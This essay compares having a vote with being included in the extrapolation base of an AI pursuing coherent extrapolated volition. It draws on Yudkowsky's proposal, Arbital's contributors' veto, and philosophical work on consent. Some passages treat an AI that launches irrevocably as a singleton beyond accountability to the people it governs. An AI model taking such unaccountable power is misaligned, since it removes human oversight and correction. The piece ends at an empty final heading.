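# How having a vote differs from being counted in an AI's extrapolated-volition target

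## A vote and a place in an extrapolation base

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a system act on the wishes that humanity would share if people knew more, reasoned better and were closer to who they want to be. Whoever builds it must decide whose wishes to include, which resembles deciding who can vote. A voting law and a CEV design both select a group of people whose wishes help determine a result that people outside the group may also have to live with. But a voter acts, whereas a person whose wishes a machine has worked out may be asleep at the time and may never hear about it. Some familiar arguments for giving people the vote plainly depend on this difference, while others probably do not.

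### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, A and B, only one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A and asks for that box. A helper knows that the diamond is in B, so giving Fred the box he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was.

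The helper who reaches for B has made a small model of Fred, corrected one belief in it and worked out what the corrected Fred would choose. That choice reflects Fred's extrapolated volition, which is what he would want if he were better informed, clearer in thought and closer to who he wishes to be. Idealisation is the set of changes that someone makes to the model before working out its wishes. Here the only change is the corrected belief about a box.

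The helper could instead have advised Fred to ask for B, opened both boxes and let him look, or left him to his mistake so that he would choose more carefully next time. Fred would still make the choice in each of these cases, whereas a helper who hands over B makes it for him, though correctly. This hardly matters when only a diamond is at stake, and most people would thank the helper, but it matters more when the choice concerns the future of everyone alive.

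It is also a very easy extrapolation. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the task is to work out what code he would want a powerful AI to run. He would need years of education rather than one corrected belief, and that education might change his values. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long schooling and argument first, and at long distance the wish would be incomprehensible to him. A person's actual decisions, including any vote, are at distance zero.

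### From one mind to one output

CEV idealises people in four ways. The first, "knew more", covers the case of the boxes. "Thought faster" covers better as well as quicker thinking. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" is a larger step. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the model reduces Fred's hatred as he hopes, the resulting Fred is horrified at the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition. The last clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people change one another's minds. Yudkowsky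 does not want the AI to work out what Fred would become alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include the people he spends time with.

The procedure then runs roughly as follows.

1. The AI forms a model of each person's mind, from a complete readout of the brain or from something more approximate.
2. It applies the four kinds of change to the models, and lets the modelled people influence one another.
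3. It estimates how firm each resulting wish is. Distance counts against a wish. So does spread, which is unpredictability in what the person would come to want, and so does muddle, which is self-contradiction, as in someone who would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
4. It looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people whose wishes are firm, without strong disagreement from others.
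5. It produces a single output from the coherent part. If the whole thing is too chaotic to extrapolate, it is supposed to stop safely and not guess.

In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means acting only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together, without assuming that all of them will.

Step 4 considers how strong and clear preferences are, not only how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to block agreement than to create it. These weightings are provisional. Later in the same essay he moves them out of the required starting procedure, partly because a rule of compromise, once in place, would be very hard to remove by compromise. The procedure still combines many minds into one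 output, which may be an instruction to replace the procedure with something else.

The AI might not even need to model each mind closely. Yudkowsky says he is trying to approximate the volition of a population, and he imagines a system that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposition, but much less confident about any one person's answer. He would like to know that his choices had played a part, since this would give "a sense of meaning and participation", but he guesses that CEV could work without it. A good opinion poll can similarly predict an election quite accurately from a small sample, but few people would count the poll as a vote by the electorate.

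The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In a later restatement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the base is everyone now alive, partly for fairness and partly to give people nothing to fight over. It includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who "can't, in their current state, vote for or against anything", so people evidently don't have to be able to take part to be in the base.

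### Who belongs to the people

Political theorists also have a membership question, which they call the boundary problem. It is the question of who should belong to the demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Song observes in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that theorists long assumed the demos was set by the borders of the nation or the state. But borders do not always settle the question. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of a referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm, in which residents of the city had a vote and people who commuted in from the suburbs did not. A vote on who belongs to the demos cannot settle the question either, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end.

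There are three main general answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle would include everyone whose interests the decision affects, the all-subjected principle everyone whom it binds or coerces, and the affinity principle those who share national, social or cultural ties. These principles pick out different groups. For example, people who breathe a neighbouring country's pollution are affected by its decisions but not bound by its laws. The first two principles would probably enlarge today's electorates considerably, which may be why they meet such resistance. Robert Goodin, in the collection edited by Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, suspects that people who already have the vote are protecting a privilege.

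All three principles use the phrase "a say", which is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of acid rain that drifts from the United States into Canada. Canadians might have a say through a vote in American elections, or because their government can bargain with Washington over emissions and compensation. Both count as having a say on some reading, and both involve Canadians or their representatives doing something.

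Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), separates the question of who makes a decision from the question of how they should make it, including which considerations they should weigh. Someone choosing whom to marry should consider the feelings of the suitors she turns down, but the suitors have no right to take part in the choice, however much it affects them. On this division, giving someone a vote answers the question of who decides, while including them in an extrapolation base looks more like an answer to how, since it tells the AI whose wishes to consult. The fit is imperfect because a rejected suitor's feelings are one consideration among several and the chooser may override them, whereas under CEV people's extrapolated wishes are meant to settle the matter. Someone in the base therefore gets much more than consideration, though it still seems wrong to say that she decides anything.

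### The same person in both positions

Suppose Fred has a vote in an ordinary election and a place in the base of a CEV system. To vote, he marks a ballot, which counts for the candidate he marked even if he mistook her for someone else. He doesn't have to do anything as a member of the base. His present decisions carry some weight as facts about him, but the extrapolation can override those that would predictably appall his later self.

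A voter can stay at home, spoil his ballot or vote no, though he has to live with the result if he is outvoted. Fred has no comparable way to keep himself out of the model. Yudkowsky does try to make room for objections. The system is supposed to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions reject the whole idea of acting on extrapolated volitions. This is a real safeguard if it works, but it depends on a prediction of what Fred would reject after idealisation, and any objection he makes now is only one piece of evidence about that.

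A vote also differs from a place in the base in accountability, which is the power of those ruled to demand reasons from a decision-maker and to sanction or remove it. Elections give voters a share of that power, though a single voter's share is small. Yudkowsky allows for an off switch before the AI goes into operation, perhaps held by a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it. The people in the base do not hold the switch. He thinks the AI must at some point start irrevocably, after which the programmers have no special role either.

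Being unable to exit an arrangement, whether alone by departure or as a group by secession, would not by itself distinguish being modelled from voting. At least some voters who dislike their government can exit, and Fred might not be able to, but that difference would come from there being only one power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton if it were powerful enough, and Fred would then have no rival power to emigrate to. A democratic world republic could also be a singleton, and its citizens would have nowhere to emigrate to either, even though they could all vote.

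### Testing an argument for inclusion

An argument for giving someone the vote may or may not also support putting her in the extrapolation base. One way to find out is to identify the premise that connects some fact about her to the conclusion that she should be included, and then check whether that premise is still true when the AI models her and she does not act.

Permanent residents who are not citizens usually cannot vote, except sometimes in local elections, as Goodin notes in Bowman's collection. Someone who thinks a woman should have a vote after fifteen years as a permanent resident might argue that decisions about schools, housing and policing can make her life better or worse. This argument relies on her having interests at stake, which is just as true when an AI only models her. If the argument works for voting, it may also work for including her in the extrapolation base.

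The supporter might instead argue that politicians neglect people who cannot vote them out. This does not support giving a person a place in the base, because it depends on the person being able to do something politicians have reason to fear. A model of her wishes cannot remove anyone from office, and the AI does not face re-election.

A trickier argument for giving her a vote is that she knows things about living there as a foreigner that the citizens do not. In an election, that knowledge may go unused unless she votes. But an AI with a detailed model of her mind would already have the knowledge, and could use it while giving her wishes no weight. So although the premise is still true, it no longer supports including her. One has to check the step from what she knows to her inclusion, which is often left unstated.

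An argument that passes the test may still be a bad one, for instance if the all-affected principle is false even for elections. If one argument fails, another may still justify including her in the base. CEV as proposed includes her anyway, along with everyone else alive, whatever her citizenship. A failure may also count against CEV itself. If the best reason for giving her a vote was that it would protect her from those in power, a place in the base does not give her that protection.

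### What the evidence can show

No system that carries out CEV exists, so all the evidence about what it would be like to be in an extrapolation base is indirect. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult a target for any project's first advanced AI, but perhaps suitable for a second.

The designers' own writings are good evidence of what they propose and why, but no evidence that it would work. Philosophical argument can establish what a given case for the vote depends on, but not how often those conditions would hold in practice. With a formal model, one can calculate how adding a voter or a volition changes a result, though the answer is only as good as the assumed rule for combining votes or volitions. In many historical cases, people were denied a vote by others who claimed to look after their interests. These cases show how such arrangements can go wrong, but the comparison with an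 AI is loose because the guardians were human beings who had interests of their own and could not read minds.

Experiments can measure how much people care about taking part and how well a machine predicts their choices. Researchers can check those predictions against what people actually choose. Yudkowsky wants to know, among other things, what someone would think after growing up for another fifty years, but nobody can ask that older person whether the model's prediction was right.

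## What the designers of CEV say about votes and membership

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is full of election language, but the procedure it describes has no election. The voters are living people in some sentences and an AI's models of people in others. Readers can easily think the proposal is more democratic than it is, and can also miss that he expects real voting to replace the extrapolation eventually. The later Arbital page, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023, is more careful. The editors usually put an asterisk after words such as "want" and "vote" when the person wanting or voting is idealised and hypothetical.

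### Voters and models of voters

Yudkowsky writes that AI programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, so a programmer's extrapolated volition would weigh as much as a fisherman's. He admits that programmers will have much more influence in practice, because they choose the starting procedure, and two acceptable-looking procedures could lead humanity to different permanent results. Even handing decisions to humanity is a decision that someone has to make. He asks programmers not to use their influence to favour themselves.

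Yudkowsky is just as unwilling to give extra weight to wise people. When a questioner suggested that a rare person or small group might have a much better vision than everyone else, he answered that weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the search would be taking over the world by proxy. The extrapolated volitions could adopt such a weighting, but only by majority vote. Even the best people alive may not be good enough, and if the AI had to extrapolate them further, it could do the same for everybody. A government worried about ignorant voters can try to educate or exclude them, but it cannot count the votes they would have cast with more education. CEV does roughly that, so there is less reason to require an educational test for membership in the extrapolation base than for voting in an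 election.

Yudkowsky is less clear about whether a majority wins. He says early on that coherence is not simply a majority vote. Yet when a questioner worries that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, he agrees that they might, and says that CEV does turn what the questioner sees as an inalienable right into a majority vote. His change of mind about the weighting rules probably explains part of the difference. He came to want "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, but he never says how strong. His examples use majorities of 80 and 95 per cent, so by "majority vote" he may mean some high level of agreement.

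The Arbital editors suggest something closer to a parliament, borrowing a model Bostrom designed for weighing rival moral theories. Each member has limited influence and can use most of it on the questions that matter most to her. If a few people strongly oppose cruelty to animals and most of the rest barely care, the few should win. But being able to concentrate influence might also help members who want to hurt everyone else, depending on where the bargaining starts.

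A place in the starting base is also insecure. The 80 per cent might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or they might extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round. Yudkowsky refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent such an expulsion. He guesses that the successor system will have one, but says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. Many constitutions protect the right to vote from an ordinary majority. CEV relies instead on a guess that most people, once extrapolated, would not want to throw the others out. The regress about who votes on who may vote ends only because the programmers pick the first electorate.

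No living member of the base votes in this process. The only actual pre-launch vote Yudkowsky mentions is one the programming team might hold on whether to abandon the AI.

### The planned switch to direct voting

Yudkowsky wants people to vote directly eventually, but he thinks it is a bad idea for now because their decisions diverge from their volitions. If most voters, like Fred, want the diamond but ask for the box without it, an honest count gets them an empty box. The gap between what they ask for and what they would want can shrink as they learn more and grow wiser. Once it is small enough, he writes, "their direct vote could determine their volition".

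Yudkowsky is pleased that the shift from extrapolated volition to voting needs no special rule. As people mature, the AI should find fewer decisions that their later selves would regret, so it would override fewer, and votes would gradually gain force.

A vote by mature people could settle questions that the extrapolation leaves unsettled. Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI cannot predict what they would come to want, and Yudkowsky wants it to leave the options open and wait for them. The vote would then matter in the way that votes normally do, but within limits that the extrapolation had set, at least until the voters replaced the system. Where the AI can predict what people would come to want, it is reasonable to worry that a vote would change nothing, because it would count only when it agreed with what the AI would have done anyway.

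The closest parallel in existing democracies is the voting age. In a discussion of infants, Yudkowsky imagines a future society that requires six-year-olds to grow into eighteen-year-olds before they decide what to become. Under CEV, every living adult starts out in roughly the child's position. But a legislature fixes the voting age in advance and anyone can check a date of birth, while probably only the AI could tell how far people's decisions still were from their volitions. Yudkowsky does not estimate how long the wait would be. He presumably wants it to end, since he describes CEV as a breathing space in which humanity can grow up, and hopes it would give emergency first aid and leave people's own work to them.

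The planned switch to direct voting suggests that a place in the base is not as good as a vote. One difference seems to be moral responsibility. Before direct voting, Yudkowsky says, it is hard to trace responsibility for a specific choice the system makes, because perhaps no human ever intended it. He assigns responsibility for the rescue as a whole to the programmers and their donors.

When asked what happens if someone disagrees with CEV's output, Yudkowsky says he thinks it is silly and even harmful to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, since it means inventing reasons against a conclusion one would otherwise have reached. But the output comes from everyone's volitions together, so an objector might be right to disagree with it. Her own extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's on the point, the extrapolation might have gone wrong, or a different starting procedure might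 have given a different result. Yudkowsky believes CEV has no moral authority and feels no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He says he needs to make his own decisions so that "someday I can grow up and vote".

For similar reasons, he wants people to work out their own philosophies, without the AI arguing with them or showing them its reasoning. If they got into the habit of consulting their extrapolated volitions instead, the AI might one day try to extrapolate how they reach their answers and find only that they ask the AI.

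This is consistent, but it is hard on someone who disagrees with CEV now. She can keep her opinion, as people who lose an election can, but they can also ask the government for its reasons and campaign for the next election. She gets no reply, for the sake of a vote she will have later. Yudkowsky would distrust a politician who claimed to follow a protester's volition, but he thinks different precautions apply to machines.

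### Why everyone now alive

Yudkowsky argues for a wide base by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an or to include only Muslims, so the best they can do is tell him to include the whole world. Yudkowsky tries to follow the advice he would give them. The argument prevents each side from singling out its own group in the rule, and nobody has to do anything to benefit from it. But it supports only a base that rival programmers could accept. A base of all the world's adults would probably also be acceptable to them, since leaving out infants does not obviously favour either side.

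The Arbital editors rely on a Schelling point, or focal point, which is an option people can settle on without much bargaining because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. Alice wants the AI to carry out hers, but she has to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who have no reason to prefer it to Bob's unless they expect it to agree better with their own. The editors say the obvious choice is then to extrapolate everyone's volition. Agreement is easier because nobody has seen the output yet, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it.

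The Arbital editors take "everyone" to mean all living humans, and they defend that choice against several wider bases, beginning with one that includes all mammals. They reply that including mammals might be a mistake, that humanity's extrapolated volitions can add them later if it is right, and that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. However, the editors notice that the same replies would justify including only the people who contributed to the project. Including everyone else might be a mistake, the contributors' own volitions could add the others later if that was right, and the others might turn out to want something horrible. The editors therefore need a reason to exclude animals while including humans who contributed nothing.

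The Arbital editors' reason for leaving some groups out is that those groups neither support nor oppose the project. Mammals are not sponsoring it or permitting it, and they will not get angry at people who try to take over the world. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are not here to protest or withdraw political support. Dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, will not rise from the grave to complain. Human infants are not sponsoring the project either, so the editors give other reasons for including small children, uncontacted tribes and any frozen patients who could later be revived. Ignoring powerless living people seems like something a jerk would do, and these people will be present in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence, and including them keeps the membership rule simple.

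The table below tries each reason on four groups. Several of the entries are judgements that the editors do not make themselves.

| Reason for including them | Small children | Uncontacted tribes | The dead | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sponsor the project or let it pass | No | No | A few contributed | No |
| They could protest or withdraw support | Only through relatives | No | No | Only through human supporters |
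| A jerk would leave them out | Yes | Yes | Less clearly | Disputed |
| They will be present in the future | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for those alive now |
| They fall under "every living human" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Past contribution does not count for much on its own. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote early on about superintelligent machines, and the Arbital editors accept that they cannot exclude him on the grounds that he contributed nothing. They leave him out anyway because he is dead and cannot object. The conduct that matters to them is what people could do now to help or obstruct the project. A member of an uncontacted tribe and her relatives have not heard of AI and can do neither, so the reasons for including her do not depend on conduct.

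But those reasons do not clearly exclude animals. Animals alive now will share at least the near future with today's children, and plenty of people think it wrong to ignore them. The Arbital editors reply that these people can spend some of their own influence within the procedure on protecting animals. A parent could protect her baby in the same way, yet the editors don't suggest leaving babies out and relying on parents to do this. The worry about strange preferences does separate a dog from a baby to some extent, but in 2004 Yudkowsky was worried about babies too. If an AI extrapolated a six-month-old purely as an individual, it might produce a "super-infant" with no wish to become an ordinary human being. He preferred a collective procedure partly because the adults' volitions could prevent this. Being present in the future is also a reason to include people not yet born, whom the base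 leaves out.

The case for stopping at living humans therefore depends heavily on the simplicity of the line and on which mistakes people can undo. Members of a base that is too narrow can widen it later if they care about those outside, but when the base is too wide, the extra members help decide whether to shrink it. In a base of all living mammals, for example, the other species might outvote the humans. This is a sensible reason to start small, but it doesn't determine how small the base should be, and a base of contributors would be smaller still.

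### The contributors' yes or no

The Arbital editors decided against a base of contributors alone, but they give contributors a separate role. They consider a case where 90 per cent of people, even after a good extrapolation, would happily allow the enslavement of artificial people as long as they themselves had rights. The project's sponsors, who belong to the other 10 per cent, would be appalled. Fairness to the 90 per cent would then be a weaker reason to share control with them, because sharing it would be unfair to the slaves. The sponsors would not be betraying their supporters either, because the 90 per cent never supported the project or even permitted it. The editors propose a check for this case.

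1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive, as though nobody were going to check it.
2. It works out a second CEV from the contributors alone, with each person weighted by contribution. This yields a yes or a no to everyone's CEV, and cannot amend it.
3. After a yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV. After a no, it extrapolates everyone again, but discards the parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power.
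4. The contributors' CEV gives a yes or a no to this fallback. After a yes, the AI carries it out, and after a no it shuts down safely so that people can think again.

In ordinary politics, people who hold a veto bargain with it, and everyone else adjusts their proposals to get past it. The Arbital editors try to remove both effects. In their design, the AI deletes any worry about the check from its models of people in general. It also deletes any calculation by the contributors that they might do better under the fallback, so that a no should mean the result is too horrible to allow.

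This brings back part of a franchise based on contribution. Everyone is in the base, but only contributors' volitions count in the check, so infants and uncontacted tribes have no part in it. The weights might reflect how much each contributor did, how much their work could reasonably have been expected to achieve, or how much they did out of what was possible. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

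In the designers' defence, the contributors have only very coarse control. Two yes-or-no answers can lead to three results: everyone's CEV, the fallback or a shutdown. Choosing among them takes about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Yudkowsky mentioned the same figure in 2004. He allowed programmers who disliked the result of their first design about three tries, and said that searching through many designs for one they liked would be gerrymandering. (Some of his substitutes would have dropped living people from the base and extrapolated an idealised generic human instead.) Limiting the number of bits does stop the contributors from filling in details to suit themselves. But a choice between two entire futures for humanity takes only one bit, so the limit doesn't reduce how much depends on their answers.

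The Arbital editors present the check as a right of refusal, arguing that fairness does not oblige the contributors to run an AI they would regret having built. This is persuasive about the shutdown, because other people would be no worse off than if the contributors had never started. It is less persuasive about the fallback. After the first result is refused, the AI may go on to govern everyone under a different result, which it reached by leaving out parts of some people's volitions. The editors reply that anyone who would act unilaterally, given the power, cannot fairly complain when others do it to her. This may answer people who would act that way, but the fallback also governs considerate people who contributed nothing and might have preferred the first result. The contributors' volitions would then have determined which result governs these people, which goes well beyond declining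 to take part.

The contributors cast no votes. A contributor who wants to stop the AI cannot say no himself, because the AI works out what his idealised self and the others would say.

### Equal weight or weight by influence

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equal weight for every living human stands out as much as the editors think. The commenter imagines Alice proposing it and Bob proposing equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence in the world. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. Each has some argument, and no proposal seems obvious enough to make the others give up theirs.

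The commenter's other, more damaging point is that equal weighting works against the editors' aim of getting people to cooperate and not fight over AI. The natural way to achieve that aim is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, but equal weighting would take away most of the influence that almost every researcher, investor and regulator now has. The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world and wanting not to be a jerk. They could divide all resources equally among the living or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either. If AI makes everybody rich, that may satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but many also want the wider world to go a certain way, and those wishes compete for resources however large the total.

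In a brief reply, the writer doubts that it will satisfy the commenter and points to two additions to the Arbital page, one on the contributors' check and one on why to include everyone. The check meets part of the objection because it gives the project's own researchers and investors a weighted veto. It probably gives nothing to a regulator or a rival billionaire who could obstruct the project without contributing to it. The addition about including everyone again relies on living humans being a simple group to pick out, which the commenter disputes.

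Equal weight does have a practical advantage that neither of them mentions. Weighting people by influence would require measuring it first, which would give them a reason to grab as much as they could beforehand. A headcount is much harder to inflate quickly. Powerful people might therefore accept equal weight if they were evenly matched and unsure who would come out ahead, though a government or company with a clear lead would have less reason to.

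If people get weight because they could otherwise cause trouble, babies and uncontacted tribes should get almost none, and those who could cause the most trouble should get the most. The Arbital editors want to give all of them equal weight. They can defend that as fairness to the powerless, which doesn't depend on anything the powerless do. But then they need to give Carol a moral argument for giving up her advantage, and can't just expect her to find the equal split obvious.

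## Acting and consenting compared with being modelled

Suppose an election official can predict Fred's votes perfectly and fills in his ballot while he sleeps. The count is the same as if Fred had voted, yet most people would call it fraud. They must therefore value something about voting besides having their preferences counted correctly.

### What a voter does

Some voting behaviour is easy to model. A well-paid surgeon might vote to raise her own taxes because she cares about other people, and her extrapolated volition would include that concern. It is harder to model a man who votes for his late father's party because he once promised to, though he thinks the promise was silly. Officials count his vote like any other, even if his reason is foolish. Idealisation is meant to correct such foolishness, so the AI might well find that a wiser version of him would drop the promise, and exclude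 it from his extrapolated volition.

Fred may also stay at home, either because he doesn't care who wins or because he despises all the candidates. A model could represent both states of mind, and CEV gives weak wishes little weight. But people who boycott an election hope to embarrass the winner with a low turnout, and an extrapolation has no turnout. People who spoil their ballots often have a similar aim, since officials in many countries publish the number of spoiled ballots.

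A voter can enter the booth intending to choose one candidate and then vote for the other. A good enough AI might have predicted the switch, but in an election it doesn't count until she makes it. A model has to start from her mind at a particular time. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory, which is separate from CEV as a design for an AI, defines what is right for a person by her mind at one moment. If she later took a pill that made her want to kill people, killing would not become right, and she would merely want something other than what is right. That is a sensible way to treat the pill, but grief and religious conversion also change people. Whoever designs an extrapolation has to decide which changes count, whereas election officials count a convert's vote without asking why she changed her mind.

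In a large electorate one vote almost never decides the result, so a person who only wanted to affect the outcome would have little reason to vote. One explanation for why she votes anyway is that she wants to express a stand, as a fan cheers for a team without expecting to change the score. A model of her can include her attitude in the count, but nobody can take a stand for her, just as playing a recording of her voice at the match would not be her cheering. She may also want others to see how many people agreed with her. Beerbohm points out in *In Our Name* (2012) that each vote changes the final tally even when it doesn't change who wins, and that the margin may affect whether a president can claim a mandate. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to show people its reasoning, so presumably nobody would see the margin in an extrapolation.

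Beerbohm's main concern is responsibility. He argues that citizens who deliberately bring about an injustice together are its coprincipals. More often they elect representatives who then act unjustly, which makes them accessories. Someone who votes against such a representative still bears some responsibility, because she supports and benefits from the institutions he works in. Refusing to vote doesn't remove responsibility either, since people can become accessories by failing to reform unjust institutions. Beerbohm wants citizens to work out their own principles of justice, protest against wrongs and try to offset them.

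Fred has done nothing that would make him a coprincipal in what the AI does. He did not choose to be in the base, and although his mind affected the result, so did the minds of babies. But Beerbohm's view of complicity is broad, and Fred might become an accessory simply by living comfortably under arrangements that are unjust to someone else. He would then have no good way to reduce his share of the responsibility. He could protest, but the AI would not need his support and might already have taken account of everything he was going to say. That seems a good reason not to blame him. He probably differs from an ordinary voter only in degree since, as a reviewer of *In Our Name* notes, voters cannot see much of what representatives do in committee or bargain away in private, and can control even less of it.

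### Whether imagined agreement counts

Defenders of elections often say that voters consent to their government. A person gives actual consent by saying yes, signing a form or doing something else she means as agreement. She gives tacit consent if she says nothing but her conduct counts as agreement, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and she stays silent. Hypothetical consent is agreement a person would give under stated conditions but has not given.

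The builders of a CEV system could ask everyone they can reach for actual consent, but Yudkowsky's proposal does not require them to. Tacit consent would be hard to claim. Silence at a meeting counts as consent because the people there heard the question and could easily have objected, whereas most people have never heard of CEV and would not know whom to tell if they objected. That leaves hypothetical consent. If the AI has correctly worked out what people would want, it may seem to follow that they would agree to it.

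The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and says the other would certainly have agreed to that beforehand. The other is about to win and refuses. Dworkin says that throwing in the hand may well be fair, but then the reason to do it is that it is fair, and what the winning player would have agreed to adds nothing. If he had really agreed, that would have been a separate reason to stop, even though the agreement now cost him money.

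A defender of CEV who says that everyone would agree to the result if they knew more is in a similar position to the player who wants to stop. If the result is good for people, the AI has a reason to bring it about, and on Dworkin's argument their imagined agreement does not give it a further reason.

It also matters why people would agree. Dworkin imagines a player who would have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted to play. People might accept CEV for a similar reason, if they thought the alternative was an AI that served its programmers or one that killed everybody. Their agreement would not show they were happy for an AI to govern them this way.

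Another of Dworkin's cases is a weaker objection to CEV. On Monday the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth, and it would be unfair for a court to make him sell at that price on Wednesday. The imagined seller knows less than the real one, but the extrapolated Fred knows more than Fred does, which makes it easier to see why Fred should care what his extrapolated self would choose.

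Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify it, because his will was already inclined that way. Light idealisation often relies on an existing inclination too. In an example from LessWrong, someone asks a friend for orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade and brings that. Similarly, Fred wants the diamond and would take box B as soon as he knew the diamond was in it.

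The hunter-gatherer Fred is different, because he has no view yet about an AI's code. He does have some relevant wishes. Yudkowsky says Fred would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is. But having that wish is far from being inclined towards any particular design.

### What hypothetical consent can and cannot replace

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent more moral weight than Dworkin does. He first answers the objection that only the reasons behind the consent matter. An unconscious patient might have accepted a transfusion because she feared death, loved life or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may transfuse her in all these cases, but in almost none where she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have consented, whatever her particular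 reason.

Enoch warns that this reply may not work if a theorist asks what someone would have agreed to if he had been rational, because that may just be asking what there is good reason to agree to. "Knew more" seems fairly safe from this problem, at least for simple facts. "Thought faster" is less safe, because it also covers thinking better. The more the AI improves Fred's judgement, the more it is looking for good answers and attributing them to Fred.

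Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a man who is afraid of needles, and the other is a woman whose Christian Science faith forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more problematic, even supposing she would not hold her faith if she were rational. The man does not identify with his fear and may want to be rid of it. The woman sees her faith as part of who she is, and Enoch calls treating her against it an assault on her self.

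This supports some of CEV's idealisation. Fred's hatred of Steve, which he hopes to outgrow, is more like the fear of needles, and the AI can leave it out without attacking anything he stands for. But if the Christian Scientist's faith is false, a version of her who knew more might lose it, and the AI would then discard the commitment that Enoch thinks the doctor has reason to respect. Under CEV, the AI is also supposed to determine which of her desires she wants in her volition before it determines what she wants. Perhaps she could insist on her faith at that stage, but Yudkowsky does not say whether this would protect a belief that more knowledge would destroy.

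Enoch calls the value at stake here nonalienation, which roughly means living by one's own deep commitments. He distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the final say about certain things. He gives the example of his daughter, who worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, and what he would have decided under better conditions is irrelevant. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but he agrees with Dworkin that it can't when the concern is sovereignty.

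He is confident that sovereignty matters in politics. Fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in a government's favour, but the government would still be a dictatorship if the governed had no say. He concludes that accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent are hopeless. A CEV system that worked perfectly would be quite like the government he describes. He relies heavily on intuition here, and someone who would be glad to live under such a government may not share it.

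A more modest view, which Enoch attributes to Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000), is that a person's imagined agreement can change her own reasons for action without directly changing how others may treat her. On this view, a correct extrapolation would give Fred a reason to go along with the AI's plans, but would not by itself permit the AI to carry them out over his objection.

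CEV might still protect sovereignty indirectly. No imagined consent can make sex permissible after a woman has refused, and Enoch adds that her ideal adviser, if told of the refusal, would very plausibly say it should stand. The extrapolated Fred may likewise want the AI to leave the actual Fred's dinner, body and religion to him. The AI would then respect Fred's decisions because it had worked out that he would want this. Fred would still have less than the final say that Enoch claims over his own salt, though he might not notice the difference from day to day.

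### Berlin's objection

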